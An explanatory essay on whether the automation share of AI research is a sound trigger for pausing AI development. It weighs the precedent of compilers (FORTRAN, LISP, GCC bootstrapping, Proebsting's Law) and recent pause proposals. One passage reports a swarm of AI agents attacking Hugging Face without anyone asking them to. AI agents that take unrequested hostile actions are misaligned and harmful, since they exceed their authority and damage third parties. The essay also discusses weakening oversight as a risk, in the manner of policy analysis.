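# Compilers, chip design software and the automation of AI research

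## The argument from older tools

Compilers and chip design software do technical work that engineers once did by hand. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Chip design software, also called electronic design automation (EDA), turns a description of a circuit into a layout that a factory can manufacture, and checks the layout. These tools took over most of the low-level work in their fields without causing runaway progress in either. Some people conclude from this that the share of AI research done by AI systems is a poor signal for when to pause AI development. Others answer that AI differs from these tools in relevant ways.

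A processor can only carry out very small steps, such as copying a number from memory, adding it to another, storing the result or jumping to a different instruction. When a programmer writes a line that multiplies a price by a quantity and adds tax, the compiler determines where in memory the three numbers are, picks the instructions that fetch, multiply, add and store, and puts them in an order that gives the right answer quickly. Without a compiler, the programmer would have to write all those instructions, and rewrite them for a processor with a different instruction set.

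Chip design software does something similar for hardware. An engineer describes how a circuit should behave, for example that it should add two numbers on each tick of the clock. One program converts that description into logic gates, the small switching circuits that compute yes-or-no functions. Other programs place every gate on the silicon, run the wires between them and check that signals arrive on time. In both programming and chip design, a person specifies what should happen and the software fills in a large amount of detail.

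### What a research explosion would be

A research explosion is progress that keeps accelerating because each advance speeds up the next. In AI, people usually call this an intelligence explosion, a phrase the early computer scientist I. J. Good used in 1964. Such an explosion requires a feedback loop, in which a tool's output improves the tool itself, as when an AI system writes code for its successor.

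A feedback loop alone doesn't show that progress will speed up, though. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of AI capability takes a year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, then in theory infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If each takes a quarter longer than the one before, progress slows down even though the loop continues. AI could be doing all of the research in either case.

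*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the automation of AI research could go. The report came out of a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. In the explosive version, AI takes over more and more of the research, and the boost over human-only work grows from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. Obstacles that seem hard at first are soon overcome because everything else is moving so fast. In the "fizzle" version, AI also does more and more of the research, but each round yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off.

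A third possibility rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science for how much a process speeds up when part of it does. If a share p of the work, measured by the time it takes people, becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster, assuming the parts must happen one after another. If automation cuts the time for 90 percent of a project to zero, the project runs ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. This large gain happens only once. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Research may then move very fast while people remain central to it.

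In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball puts rough numbers on the uncertainty. He starts from an industry estimate that human researchers at a single lab improve the efficiency of their algorithms by about 400 percent a year. In every case he considers, the lab then has ten times as many researchers, most of them automated. The rate might rise to 4,000 percent, which he thinks unlikely. It might double to 800 percent, or rise by only a fifth to 480 percent. In his most pessimistic case, the automated researchers find only the gains that people would have found anyway, but sooner.

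### Reasons to slow down, and what would set off a slowdown

Toner and colleagues expect human oversight to weaken as AI systems do more of the research, because people will understand less of the output and have less time to review it, and competition pushes companies to hurry. Faster progress also leaves outsiders less time to notice a dangerous new capability and respond. The acceleration could happen inside a company with few visible signs until the resulting systems began to operate outside it.

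Errors might also compound if each generation of AI trains the next. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives the example of a 99.9 percent accurate alignment technique, a method for making an AI system act as its developers intend. With compounding errors, its accuracy would drop to about 95 percent after 50 generations and about 60 percent after 500. Clark estimates at least a 60 percent chance that AI research and development will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

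In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly, he writes, because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he and others call recursive self-improvement. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the time to serve a broader purpose, letting society "harden" around new capabilities, according to remarks quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma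 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A pause trigger is a measurement that starts a slowdown or halt when it reaches a stated value. The best-known recent appeal about the pace of AI development, "Pacing the Frontier", contains no such value. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed it in July 2026, and Clark reprints it in full in *Import AI 467*. The signatories write that leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", but they don't define "close" or give a percentage. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the statement as a request to prepare for coordination later, with no call to change the pace now.

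State lawmakers went further in September. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) call on AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, with outside verification. They want the companies to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race for capabilities. This is a condition of sorts for easing off, but the lawmakers give no numerical threshold.

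Amodei's September essay defines pacing as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and says that pacing does not mean halting training. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that he also suggested a "speed limit" on the rate of recursive self-improvement. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), makes speed limits one of five principles for legislation, while calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) says the limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. A hostile account, *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), adds that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work.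 The wait starts when a new model that advances the frontier arrives, whether AI did a tenth of the research behind it or nearly all.

Other proposals use other measurements:

- Several AI companies, Toner and colleagues note, treat the capability to automate AI research as a trigger for stronger safety and security measures. This is a matter of what a model can do, which may differ from how much of the work it does.
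- An earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, ties a pause to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous ones.
- OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as TheZvi, in *AI #196*, reports.

Some politicians want a pause with no threshold. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna as saying that "we must pause recursive self improving AI".

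A different kind of rule would be tied to the automation share, the part of a body of work that machines do, and would require a pause when AI does a stated percentage of AI research. Company figures make such a rule easy to imagine. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that the company merges into its systems. The argument from older tools bears on this kind of rule.

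### The argument in steps

The argument is short.

1. Older tools took over nearly all of some body of technical work. Compilers took over the writing of machine instructions, and chip design software took over the placing and wiring of gates.
2. No research explosion followed.
3. So a high automation share is not sufficient for a research explosion.

This is an argument by counterexample, so one sound case is enough. If compilers qualify, the conclusion holds whether or not chip design software does. A stronger version adds that these tools had feedback loops of their own, since people write compilers in languages that compilers translate, and chip design software runs on chips that earlier versions of it helped design. According to this version, even a high share combined with a feedback loop is not sufficient.

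The conclusion is narrower than it may sound. It leaves open whether AI research will explode, and whether a high share is necessary for an explosion, in which case every explosion would involve reaching one first. Nor does a high share have to be sufficient for an explosion to be a useful signal for a pause. A fever isn't sufficient for pneumonia, yet doctors still take temperatures. The advice about pausing needs the further premise that a high share is about as weak a predictor of what comes next in AI research as it was in programming or circuit design, which requires the cases to be alike in whatever produces explosions.

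An opponent could dispute the first step, because compilers may have taken over all of the translating but only a modest part of programmers' work, in which case the share they automated was never high in the relevant sense. An opponent could also dispute the second step, because computing improved very quickly for decades and people can disagree about how fast counts as an explosion. Or an opponent could accept the first three steps but reject the added premise, because a compiler does one fixed kind of job, while AI systems may come to do the rest of the research as well, including choosing what to work on.

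A separate and stronger claim is that the automated share of AI research has no definite value. Any percentage depends on which tasks are counted and in what unit, and the tasks change as tools take over some of them. Compilers now do nearly all of the translation into machine code that programmers once did by hand, but they do almost none of what programmers spend their days on now, because that work no longer includes translation. If the claim is right, "pause at 90 percent" has no settled meaning until someone specifies the tasks and the unit.

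The two claims are independent. Even if researchers agreed on a list of tasks and a way of counting, so that the share had a definite value, a high value might not be sufficient for an explosion. And even if an explosion always followed once AI did everything, by any count, the percentages along the way might have no single value. Anyone who holds both claims also has to specify a fixed list of work for the "nearly all" in the first step, because "nearly all" is itself a share.

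### Who holds the comparison and who rejects it

Toner and colleagues start their report with two opposed views of researchers' use of AI. Some observers see it as the early stages of the loop that Good described. Others consider it mundane, comparable to "modern programming languages instead of machine code or digital spreadsheets instead of paper". The report attributes these views to observers in general, without naming workshop participants, and draws no conclusion about pause triggers from the comparison.

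Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, makes the comparison at more length in a machine learning conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He says that successive waves of tools since the days of machine code have each raised programmers' productivity nearly tenfold, while employment in software engineering has grown roughly 10,000-fold. He sees AI coding as a continuation of this pattern. By his account, writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job to begin with, and the work of deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what is released may be growing.

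Narayanan, however, draws a conclusion about jobs from the comparison with older tools and does not use it to give advice about pausing. He says his framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He also thinks people use that term for very different things, from a system that tries many small changes and keeps the ones that work to one that replaces the creativity of the whole worldwide community of AI researchers.

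On the other side, Clark thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but finds it unclear how much of AI research it can automate. He argues that this gap may not matter much, because most progress comes from scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI systems with few original ideas could therefore still improve themselves, though more slowly. Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement is already starting across the industry. *When AI builds itself*, from his company, Anthropic, is a little more guarded: "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable."

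More data on the share of tasks that can be automated may not bring the two sides together. The workshop participants with strong views fell into two clusters, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off earlier. Toner and colleagues found that each cluster could reconcile its view with evidence that seemed to favor the other. People who expect fast progress see a rising share of automatable tasks as a means of automating the rest. People who expect slow progress reply that the tasks now going to AI are unusually easy to specify and check, so quick gains on them only mean reaching the next obstacle sooner.

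## FORTRAN and the first compilers

Compilers are a good counterexample only if they took over a large part of programmers' work. Around 1950, people did nearly all of that work by hand. By late 1958, IBM's FORTRAN compiler was producing more than half of the instructions for the IBM 704, a large scientific computer. FORTRAN's developers recorded which steps they had automated and roughly how much money this saved.

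### Programming by hand

John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project, called the programming of the early 1950s "a black art" in his memoir *Programming in America in the 1950s* (Backus, 1976). A programmer had a problem, a machine manual and perhaps a small library of subroutines, which are ready-made pieces of code for common tasks such as taking a square root. Programmers couldn't understand one another's programs well enough to adapt them, so they had to start again with each problem. One IBM machine had a memory of 150 words and read numbers and instructions from punched paper tape. The staff eventually traced its intermittent errors to a loop of tape that someone had glued with a twist, which made the machine read each number backwards on every second turn.

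The work went roughly like this:

1. Work out a method for solving the problem, usually a set of formulas and an order for computing them.
2. Choose machine instructions that carry out the method.
3. Decide which memory cell will hold each number and each instruction.
4. Write every instruction as a string of digits.
5. Run the program, find the errors and correct them.

The computers made choosing instructions harder. Many had no index registers, which are small counters for stepping through a list. Many also lacked built-in floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers together. Programmers had to build both out of simpler operations. Some machines could compute AND but not OR, according to Backus's *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981).

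### One formula, twelve instructions

A standard formula for one root of a quadratic equation shows how much detail this involved. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, use it as their first example:

root = (−(B/2) + √((B/2)² − AC)) / A

In FORTRAN the whole program is one statement:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

The table below shows it translated into instructions for a simplified, imaginary computer. This computer does all its arithmetic in one place, the accumulator, and each instruction refers to one memory cell or subroutine. The right-hand column shows the number in the accumulator after each step when A is 2, B is −12 and C is 10.

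| Step | Instruction | Accumulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load A | 2 |
| 2 | Multiply by C | 20 |
| 3 | Store in cell P | 20 |
| 4 | Load B | −12 |
| 5 | Divide by the constant 2 | −6 |
| 6 | Store in cell H | −6 |
| 7 | Multiply by H | 36 |
| 8 | Subtract P | 16 |
| 9 | Run the square-root subroutine | 4 |
| 10 | Subtract H | 10 |
| 11 | Divide by A | 5 |
| 12 | Store in cell ROOT | 5 |

The result is correct, since 5 is a root of 2x² − 12x + 10. One statement replaces twelve instructions, not counting those in the square-root subroutine.

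Even in a program this short, the order of the calculations matters. A programmer who began with (B/2)² would need two more instructions, one to store it while computing A × C and one to fetch it back. B/2 also appears twice in the formula, so computing it once and keeping it in cell H avoids repeating the calculation. The FORTRAN compiler did this too, and it squared B/2 by multiplying instead of calling a slower general routine for powers.

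A programmer working entirely by hand then had to turn the table into digits. If the code for "load" were 10 and A were in cell 500, the first line would become 10 500. If the programmer later added an instruction near the start of a long program, everything after it would move by one cell, and many of the addresses already written down would be wrong.

### Assemblers and Hopper's A-0

An assembler supplies the numerical codes and keeps track of most of the addresses. When the programmer writes "LOAD A", the assembler substitutes the numerical code and an address. *Evolution of Compilers* (Jensen, 1966) defines an assembler in much the same way and adds that a compiler accepts more complex instructions. With a basic assembler, the programmer still has to work out all twelve lines.

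Grace Hopper, a mathematician at the company developing the UNIVAC computer, concentrated on reusing subroutines. In 1952 she developed A-0, which the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Captain Grace Hopper* calls the first compiler. Her paper *The Education of a Computer* (Hopper, 1952) describes how such a system should work. The programmer uses a catalogue of subroutines to give the computer information about the problem, without having to know the instruction code. A "compiling routine" then puts the program together.

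Hopper wrote that the aim was to replace the human brain "as far as possible" with a computer, which History of Information's *Grace Hopper Writes "The Education of a Computer"* describes as a radical statement at the time. She also planned for the computer to work out the formulas for a function's derivatives. The introduction to a 1988 reprint of Hopper's *Education of a Computer* points out that this was before programmers had assembly languages of the later kind.

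The systems people could use in the next two years did much less. By early 1954 Hopper's group had reached version A-2. For each operation, users had to supply the name of the subroutine and the location of every argument and result. If the library had nothing suitable, they had to write machine code and insert it. Backus, working from one rather unclear article from the time, concluded that they also had to assign working storage by hand. A-2 did insert addresses into the subroutines and divide long programs into pieces that fit in memory.

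The first programs called "compilers" did only part of what a compiler does today. The meaning of "automatic programming" also changed. Backus recalls that to many programmers in 1954 it meant writing short names for operations and addresses, as an assembler allows, while to others it meant fetching subroutines from a library. A few years later Backus was using it for FORTRAN. Each time, "automatic" described the work done by the newest tool, and people still called the work they did themselves programming.

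### How FORTRAN competed with hand coding

At least one compiler accepted algebra before FORTRAN did. J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had it running by May 1953, according to *Transcript of Presentation*, the text of a talk Backus gave in 1978. It slowed the computer down about tenfold, partly because the machine had so little memory, and most programmers ignored it.

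Slow systems like this one had convinced programmers that nobody could automate the writing of efficient code. Backus compares these programmers to a priesthood. They welcomed help with drudgery but thought it foolish to imagine a mechanical process doing the inventive part.

The 704 made the problem harder. On earlier machines, programs spent most of their time in floating-point subroutines, so clumsy code elsewhere made little difference. The 704 had built-in index registers and did floating-point arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, which left "nowhere to hide" inefficiency, as Backus puts it. His team feared that few people would accept FORTRAN if its programs ran at half the speed of handwritten ones.

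Much of the compiler therefore dealt with efficiency. A computer may store a table of numbers column by column in one long sequence of cells. A program can then calculate an entry's address from scratch by multiplying the column number by the length of a column and adding the row number and a starting address. A good programmer working through the table avoids the multiplication by adding a constant to the previous address. The FORTRAN compiler analyzed the loops in a program to find where it could use the same shortcut.

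Another problem was that the 704 had only three index registers. The first parts of the compiler wrote code as if there were no limit. A later part simulated the program, choosing randomly at each branch, to estimate which stretches would run most often. The next part rewrote the code to use only three registers, putting the extra loads and stores in the less-used stretches where possible.

The FORTRAN compiler worked so well that it surprised the people who built it. They would suspect an error in its output, study the code and find that it was correct. Backus says that other compilers didn't match FORTRAN's treatment of loops and tables until the mid-1960s. So in 1957 a machine was already doing skilled work that experts had thought couldn't be automated, sometimes in ways its designers wouldn't have thought of.

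People had to supply all the ideas behind the FORTRAN compiler. It took two and a half years and about 18 person-years of work. For most of that time, the team thought it was six months from finishing.

### What FORTRAN saved

Backus had proposed FORTRAN to save money. In 1954, he writes, a computer center's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. If a center spent $1 million on programmers and $1 million on the computer, up to $1.5 million of the $2 million went to programming and debugging, which is the source of his often-repeated figure of three-quarters.

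In its first report, in November 1954, the team predicted that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later called this hopelessly optimistic. By 1957 he and his colleagues claimed instead that FORTRAN cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the work they had been. Their example was a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but the programmer found the faulty statement and corrected it. He thought coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. The team had picked this example itself and admitted that a single case is seldom a good measure.

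Better figures came after a year of general use. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reports that one FORTRAN statement produced seven machine instructions on average, not counting subroutines, so the 47-statement program, with about 21 instructions per statement, was far from typical. The Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful records, found that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with an assembler. Users found that the compiled programs ran at about the same speed as handwritten ones.

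The sevenfold reduction in lines thus came with only a fourfold reduction in cost. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of programs. Still, one would expect such a gap if deciding what to write took up much of the remaining time.

The saving on a whole project was smaller again. Backus says that programming and debugging with an assembler usually made up between half and three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem. If FORTRAN cut that part to a quarter of its former cost and left the rest unchanged, the total would fall to about 63 percent of the old one where the part had been half, and to about 44 percent where it had been three-quarters. A computer center could then solve between 1.6 and 2.3 times as many problems for the same money. Even if programming and debugging had become free, the factor would have been only two to four, because running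 the programs still cost money.

These sums leave out the cost of compiling. The FORTRAN compiler produced about 100 instructions a minute, so compiling a long program could occupy an expensive computer for some time. Backus and Heising (1964) note in *FORTRAN* that compiling was often a significant part of the total running time, particularly for small programs that people used once.

### The 1958 survey

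Computer centers took up FORTRAN quickly. In April 1958, a year after IBM distributed it, more than half of 26 surveyed sites with an IBM 704 computer used FORTRAN for over half of their problems. Many used it for 80 percent or more, and almost all used it for at least some.

The better-known figure in the same 1958 paper is Backus's estimate that FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for 66 machines. These were at some 60 sites that SHARE, the 704 users' organization, listed as able to run FORTRAN. Backus bases the estimate on reports of usage, and in the paper's summary he writes only that FORTRAN is "thought" to have produced that much. Counting instructions rather than statements also makes a large difference, because each statement a programmer wrote produced about seven instructions.

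Backus's figure covers only the 704, a scientific machine whose users had many formulas to compute. In the same paper, he says that automatic programming for business data still faced several difficult problems, since existing languages were often too rigid. Later accounts sometimes overstate the figure's scope. Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, writes that over half of all code running on IBM computers came from FORTRAN.

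At some sites the share rose much higher. George Ryckman of General Motors said, in remarks printed with the *Transcript of Question and Answer Session* from the same 1978 conference, that the company's research laboratories eventually used FORTRAN for nearly all their computing. By 1978 FORTRAN's share there had fallen to half, because PL/I, another high-level language, had taken over the rest.

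### The feedback loop Backus expected

Backus presented his 1958 paper at a symposium on the "mechanisation of thought processes". He ended it by arguing that writing an efficient program for a complex task can reasonably count as thinking, and he predicted that progress in making machines think would therefore lead to better automatic programming. This would in turn help research on thinking machines, because researchers could build experimental programs too long to write by hand.

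He had examples of the second half of this loop. John McCarthy of MIT was using FORTRAN for a chess program, and Herbert Gelernter and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM were using it for a program that proved geometry theorems and was going to need about 16,000 machine instructions. Some of these users felt the work would have been virtually impossible if they had also had to handle the details of machine code.

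As early as 1958, a tool that automated programming was speeding up research in what is now called AI, and its inventor expected that research to improve the tool. No explosion followed in the next few decades. FORTRAN made it easier to try out an idea about chess or geometry, but researchers still had to come up with the ideas and judge the results, and the feedback loop could run no faster than they did this work.

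### More programmers and a different job

FORTRAN also changed who could program. Backus's team wanted engineers and scientists to write their own programs, and several courses for people who had never programmed lasted only one to three days. Hopper's group developed a business language called B-0, later renamed FLOW-MATIC. The introduction to Hopper's talk at the 1978 conference describes FLOW-MATIC as one of the main sources for COBOL, which became widely used in business.

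The number of programming jobs grew after compilers arrived. Narayanan's figure of 10,000-fold growth in software engineering jobs can't be used to measure how much compilers contributed, because it runs up to the present and computers also became much cheaper and more common. Haldar describes the 1960s as a time of rapid expansion, when companies took a few months to train ordinary employees to write COBOL, but he doesn't say how many programmers there were.

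The amount of software grew too. The first FORTRAN programs ranged from about 100 to 7,500 machine instructions, and the geometry program was already expected to be twice as long as the longest of them. If a statement takes less work to write, people can write longer programs and take on problems they would earlier have left alone. That extra demand may explain why employment rose even though each program took less work.

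Programmers' work shifted toward deciding what a program should do. Haldar connects this with the spread of the title "analyst" in the 1960s, and with employers who began to value understanding the business over knowing the machine. The older skills remained useful for some time. *Session 10* (Mersel, 1960) records Mersel's warning at a symposium on machine translation that a scientist using a compiler still had to know the machine to stay out of trouble. He added that the scientist also had to know the problem, because a machine is "an idiot". People also went on writing assembly code for parts of a program that didn't suit FORTRAN.

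### Accidental and essential difficulty

The best-known explanation of why compilers, despite their success, left so much for people to do comes from Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he divides the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties, such as having to keep track of memory addresses, come from the tools and machines of the day. Essential difficulties belong to the problem itself, such as working out what a payroll program should do for every kind of employee and keeping those rules consistent.

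Brooks argued that high-level languages had removed a great deal of accidental difficulty, a gain that can be made only once. He applied the arithmetic of Amdahl's law to the work that remained and concluded that removing all the remaining accidental difficulties couldn't make programmers ten times as productive unless those difficulties took up more than nine-tenths of the work.

A weakness of Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental difficulties is that people may not be able to tell in advance which difficulties are essential. Expert programmers in 1954 were sure that writing efficient code required human invention, and within three years a compiler was doing it. Brooks could answer that this difficulty was accidental all along, but if the only test is whether someone later automates the work, we can't use the distinction to predict where automation will stop. It explains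 why compilers stopped where they did, but it is a much less useful guide to tools of a different kind.

Backus thought that programmers in the late 1970s still faced a great deal of what Brooks would call accidental difficulty. He had come to regard FORTRAN and its successors as weak aids that forced people to think about single words and addresses instead of the result as a whole. The next revolution in programming, he wrote, would require both a far more powerful language and a way to run its programs at not much greater cost. He believed such languages would already have been in use if anyone had found a way to run them efficiently enough.

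## Compilers that compile themselves

The feedback loop that Backus expected ran through human researchers, but a compiler can also be part of a much shorter loop. A compiler is itself a program, so one written in the language it translates can translate its own source code. An optimizing compiler, which makes programs faster as it translates them, then makes itself faster too, but the gain stops after one round. Programmers have used compilers in this way since the early 1960s.

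### The LISP compiler

An early example comes from LISP, a language that McCarthy and his colleagues at MIT developed for AI research. LISP programs normally ran on an interpreter, which carries out a program piece by piece without first translating it into machine code. This is slow because the interpreter has to analyze a piece again every time the program repeats it.

Robert Brayton wrote the first LISP compiler in assembly language between 1957 and 1960. According to Blair's account of the early LISP compilers, Klim Maling wrote another in LISP itself during those years, but the group apparently dropped it because one in assembly language would "obviously" be faster. After Brayton left MIT, his compiler proved hard to maintain. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote a replacement in LISP, and the *LISP 1.5 Programmers Manual* (Levin, 1962) credits them with it.

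Their compiler translated itself in four steps:

1. Hart and Levin wrote the compiler as a set of LISP functions.
2. The interpreter ran these functions, slowly.
3. Hart and Levin gave the running compiler its own functions as input.
4. The compiler produced machine code for them, which replaced the interpreted versions in memory.

Hart and Levin expected compiled functions to run about 40 times as fast as interpreted ones. Olsen, in *The First Lisp Compiler*, attributes this partly to an inefficient interpreter. He also points out that Donald Knuth's RUNCIBLE might have an equal claim to be the first compiler that compiled itself.

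If the compiler sped up as much as other functions did, compiling itself once made it 40 times faster. A second round would have run 40 times faster than the first but produced the same machine code.

### GCC's three builds

GCC, a free compiler in wide use, does this routinely. A standard installation from source code builds the compiler three times:

- The compiler already on the computer translates GCC's source code. The result is stage 1.
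- Stage 1 translates the same source code into stage 2.
- Stage 2 translates it once more into stage 3.

Stages 1 and 2 both follow the rules in GCC's source code, but they may differ a good deal because the older compiler that produced stage 1 may have chosen less efficient instructions. Stages 2 and 3 should be identical, because *Makefile Targets*, a page of GCC's manual, requires the compiler to produce the same files "regardless of how it itself was compiled". A command checks that they match. An older version of GCC's installation guide warns that a mismatch normally means stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is potentially a serious bug.

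GCC's developers treat any difference between stages 2 and 3 as a sign that something has gone wrong. If self-compiling led to runaway improvement, stage 3 would instead be better than stage 2, and a fourth stage would be better still. GCC's current installation guide mentions that a compiler built in three stages "could also have better performance", but that gain comes from replacing stage 1 with stage 2.

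### An example with numbers

Suppose a compiler's optimizations let any program do 20 percent more work in the same time. A simple, non-optimizing compiler first translates the optimizing compiler's source code, producing version A. Version A takes 60 seconds to compile the same source code into version B. Version B runs 20 percent faster than A, so it needs only 50 seconds to produce version C.

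| Version | Produced by | Time to compile the source code | Speed of the programs it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Simple compiler | 60 seconds | 1.2 times unoptimized speed |
| B | A | 50 seconds | 1.2 times unoptimized speed |
| C | B | 50 seconds | 1.2 times unoptimized speed |

B and C are the same program. A compiler's output depends only on the source code it receives and the rules it follows. If S is the source code and A(S) is what A produces from it, then B = A(S) and C = B(S). A and B follow the same rules, so B(S) = A(S), and therefore C = B. Mathematicians call B a fixed point because compiling S with B produces B again.

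The last column of the table never changes. The compiler gets through its list of optimizations faster, but the list doesn't get any longer. To add an optimization, someone has to think of it, write the code and check that it never changes what a program does. A faster compiler helps a little because its developers spend less time waiting for test builds, but waiting is only part of their work.

Self-compiling compilers support the stronger version of the argument from older tools, which includes a feedback loop. The compiler does all the translating and produces a faster version of itself. But the support is weaker than it looks, because this loop passes on only speed. Someone who expects an explosion in AI research can accept all of this about GCC and still think that a loop that passed on better ideas would behave differently.

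### Proebsting's Law

People have kept adding optimizations, but progress has been slow. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed a counterpart to Moore's Law, the observation that chip capacity doubles every 18 to 24 months. Proebsting's Law is that better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years.

Proebsting assumed that compiler optimizations made programs about four times as fast and that researchers had been working on them for about 36 years. A factor of four is two doublings, or one every 18 years. Scott (2001) points out in *On Proebsting's Law* that Proebsting picked 4 and 36 so that the result would resemble the 18 months of Moore's Law.

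Scott carried out a test that Proebsting had suggested. He measured the speed of a standard set of benchmark programs on a workstation with the compiler's optimizations switched off, then compared the results with the best speeds the manufacturer had reported for a nearly identical machine.

| | Integer programs | Floating-point programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | 8 | 9 |
| Average speedup from optimization | 3.3 times | 8.1 times |
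| Range | 2.4 to 5.0 times | 3.5 to 17.3 times |
| Average gain per year since 1955 | 2.8 percent | 4.9 percent |

At these rates, speed doubles about every 25 years for the integer programs, which are closer to ordinary software, and about every 15 years for the floating-point programs, which do scientific calculations. Scott put the gain from hardware at 60 percent a year. GCC, one of his integer programs, ran 2.8 times as fast with optimization as without, which gives a rough idea of the one-time speedup a compiler can get by optimizing itself.

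The test has some weaknesses. Even with optimizations off, the compiler Scott used for the integer programs still improved its code in ways the earliest compilers may not have, so the speedup since 1955 may be larger than 3.3. For the floating-point programs, his unoptimized figures came from GNU's Fortran compiler, so part of the factor of 8.1 may come from differences between compilers. The yearly rates also assume steady progress, but FORTRAN's compiled programs already ran about as fast as handwritten ones in 1958, which suggests that a good part of the gain came at the very start.

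A later test, also called *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compared an old compiler with a new one directly. It built a graphics library of about 8,500 lines with versions of LLVM, a set of compiler components behind many current compilers, from April 2010 and August 2020. Under Proebsting's Law, the newer compiler's code should run about 1.5 times as fast. Most of it ran only 10 to 20 percent faster, and a few routines became slightly slower. The paper suggested changing the law to a doubling every 50 years, but called its own test unscientific. The library's programmers had already tuned it by hand, which may have left the compiler little to improve.

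The newer version also took more than twice as long to compile the library with optimizations on. A compiler that built itself with these extra optimizations would regain perhaps 10 to 20 percent of its speed, but it would have twice as much work to do. Lengthening the list of optimizations over that decade therefore made the compiler slower overall, at least on this library.

These figures don't cover everything compiler research achieved. Computational Complexity's *moores law of code optimization* (2015), a blog post, mentions the objection that some optimizations eventually move into the hardware, where they count as progress in chips. Scott also cites the computer scientist Bill Pugh, who thought optimization mattered most when it let programmers use convenient language features without slowing their programs down. The benefit would then be more software for the same effort, which a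 test of program speed can't measure.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on compilers

Self-compiling compilers came up in a late 2008 debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. They argued in a series of blog posts about whether AI could improve itself very quickly, a scenario they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

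Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which chooses a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He wrote that tools often help improve other tools, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

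The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built software to help it build better software. The team made remarkable things, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that even a preview of modern software wouldn't have made much difference, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

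Yudkowsky answered that some loops are much weaker than others, and gave the optimizing compiler as one example. In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), he explains that running a compiler on its own source code twice should give the same output both times. The optimizations make the compiler faster but "do not improve its ability to improve itself".

He then considered an exception. Some compilers might have so many possible optimizations to search through that they run out of time and use only the ones they have found. A faster version could search further in the same time, so compiling the compiler a second time would produce a different result from the first. Suppose the first round makes the compiler 20 percent faster, and each round's gain is proportional to the amount of searching. With 20 percent more searching, the second round gives a total gain of 24 percent (20 percent times 1.2). The third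 gives 24.8 percent, and the total never passes 25 percent, because each extra gain is a fifth of the one before. Yudkowsky calls this ratio k, and the total gain stays finite as long as k is below 1.

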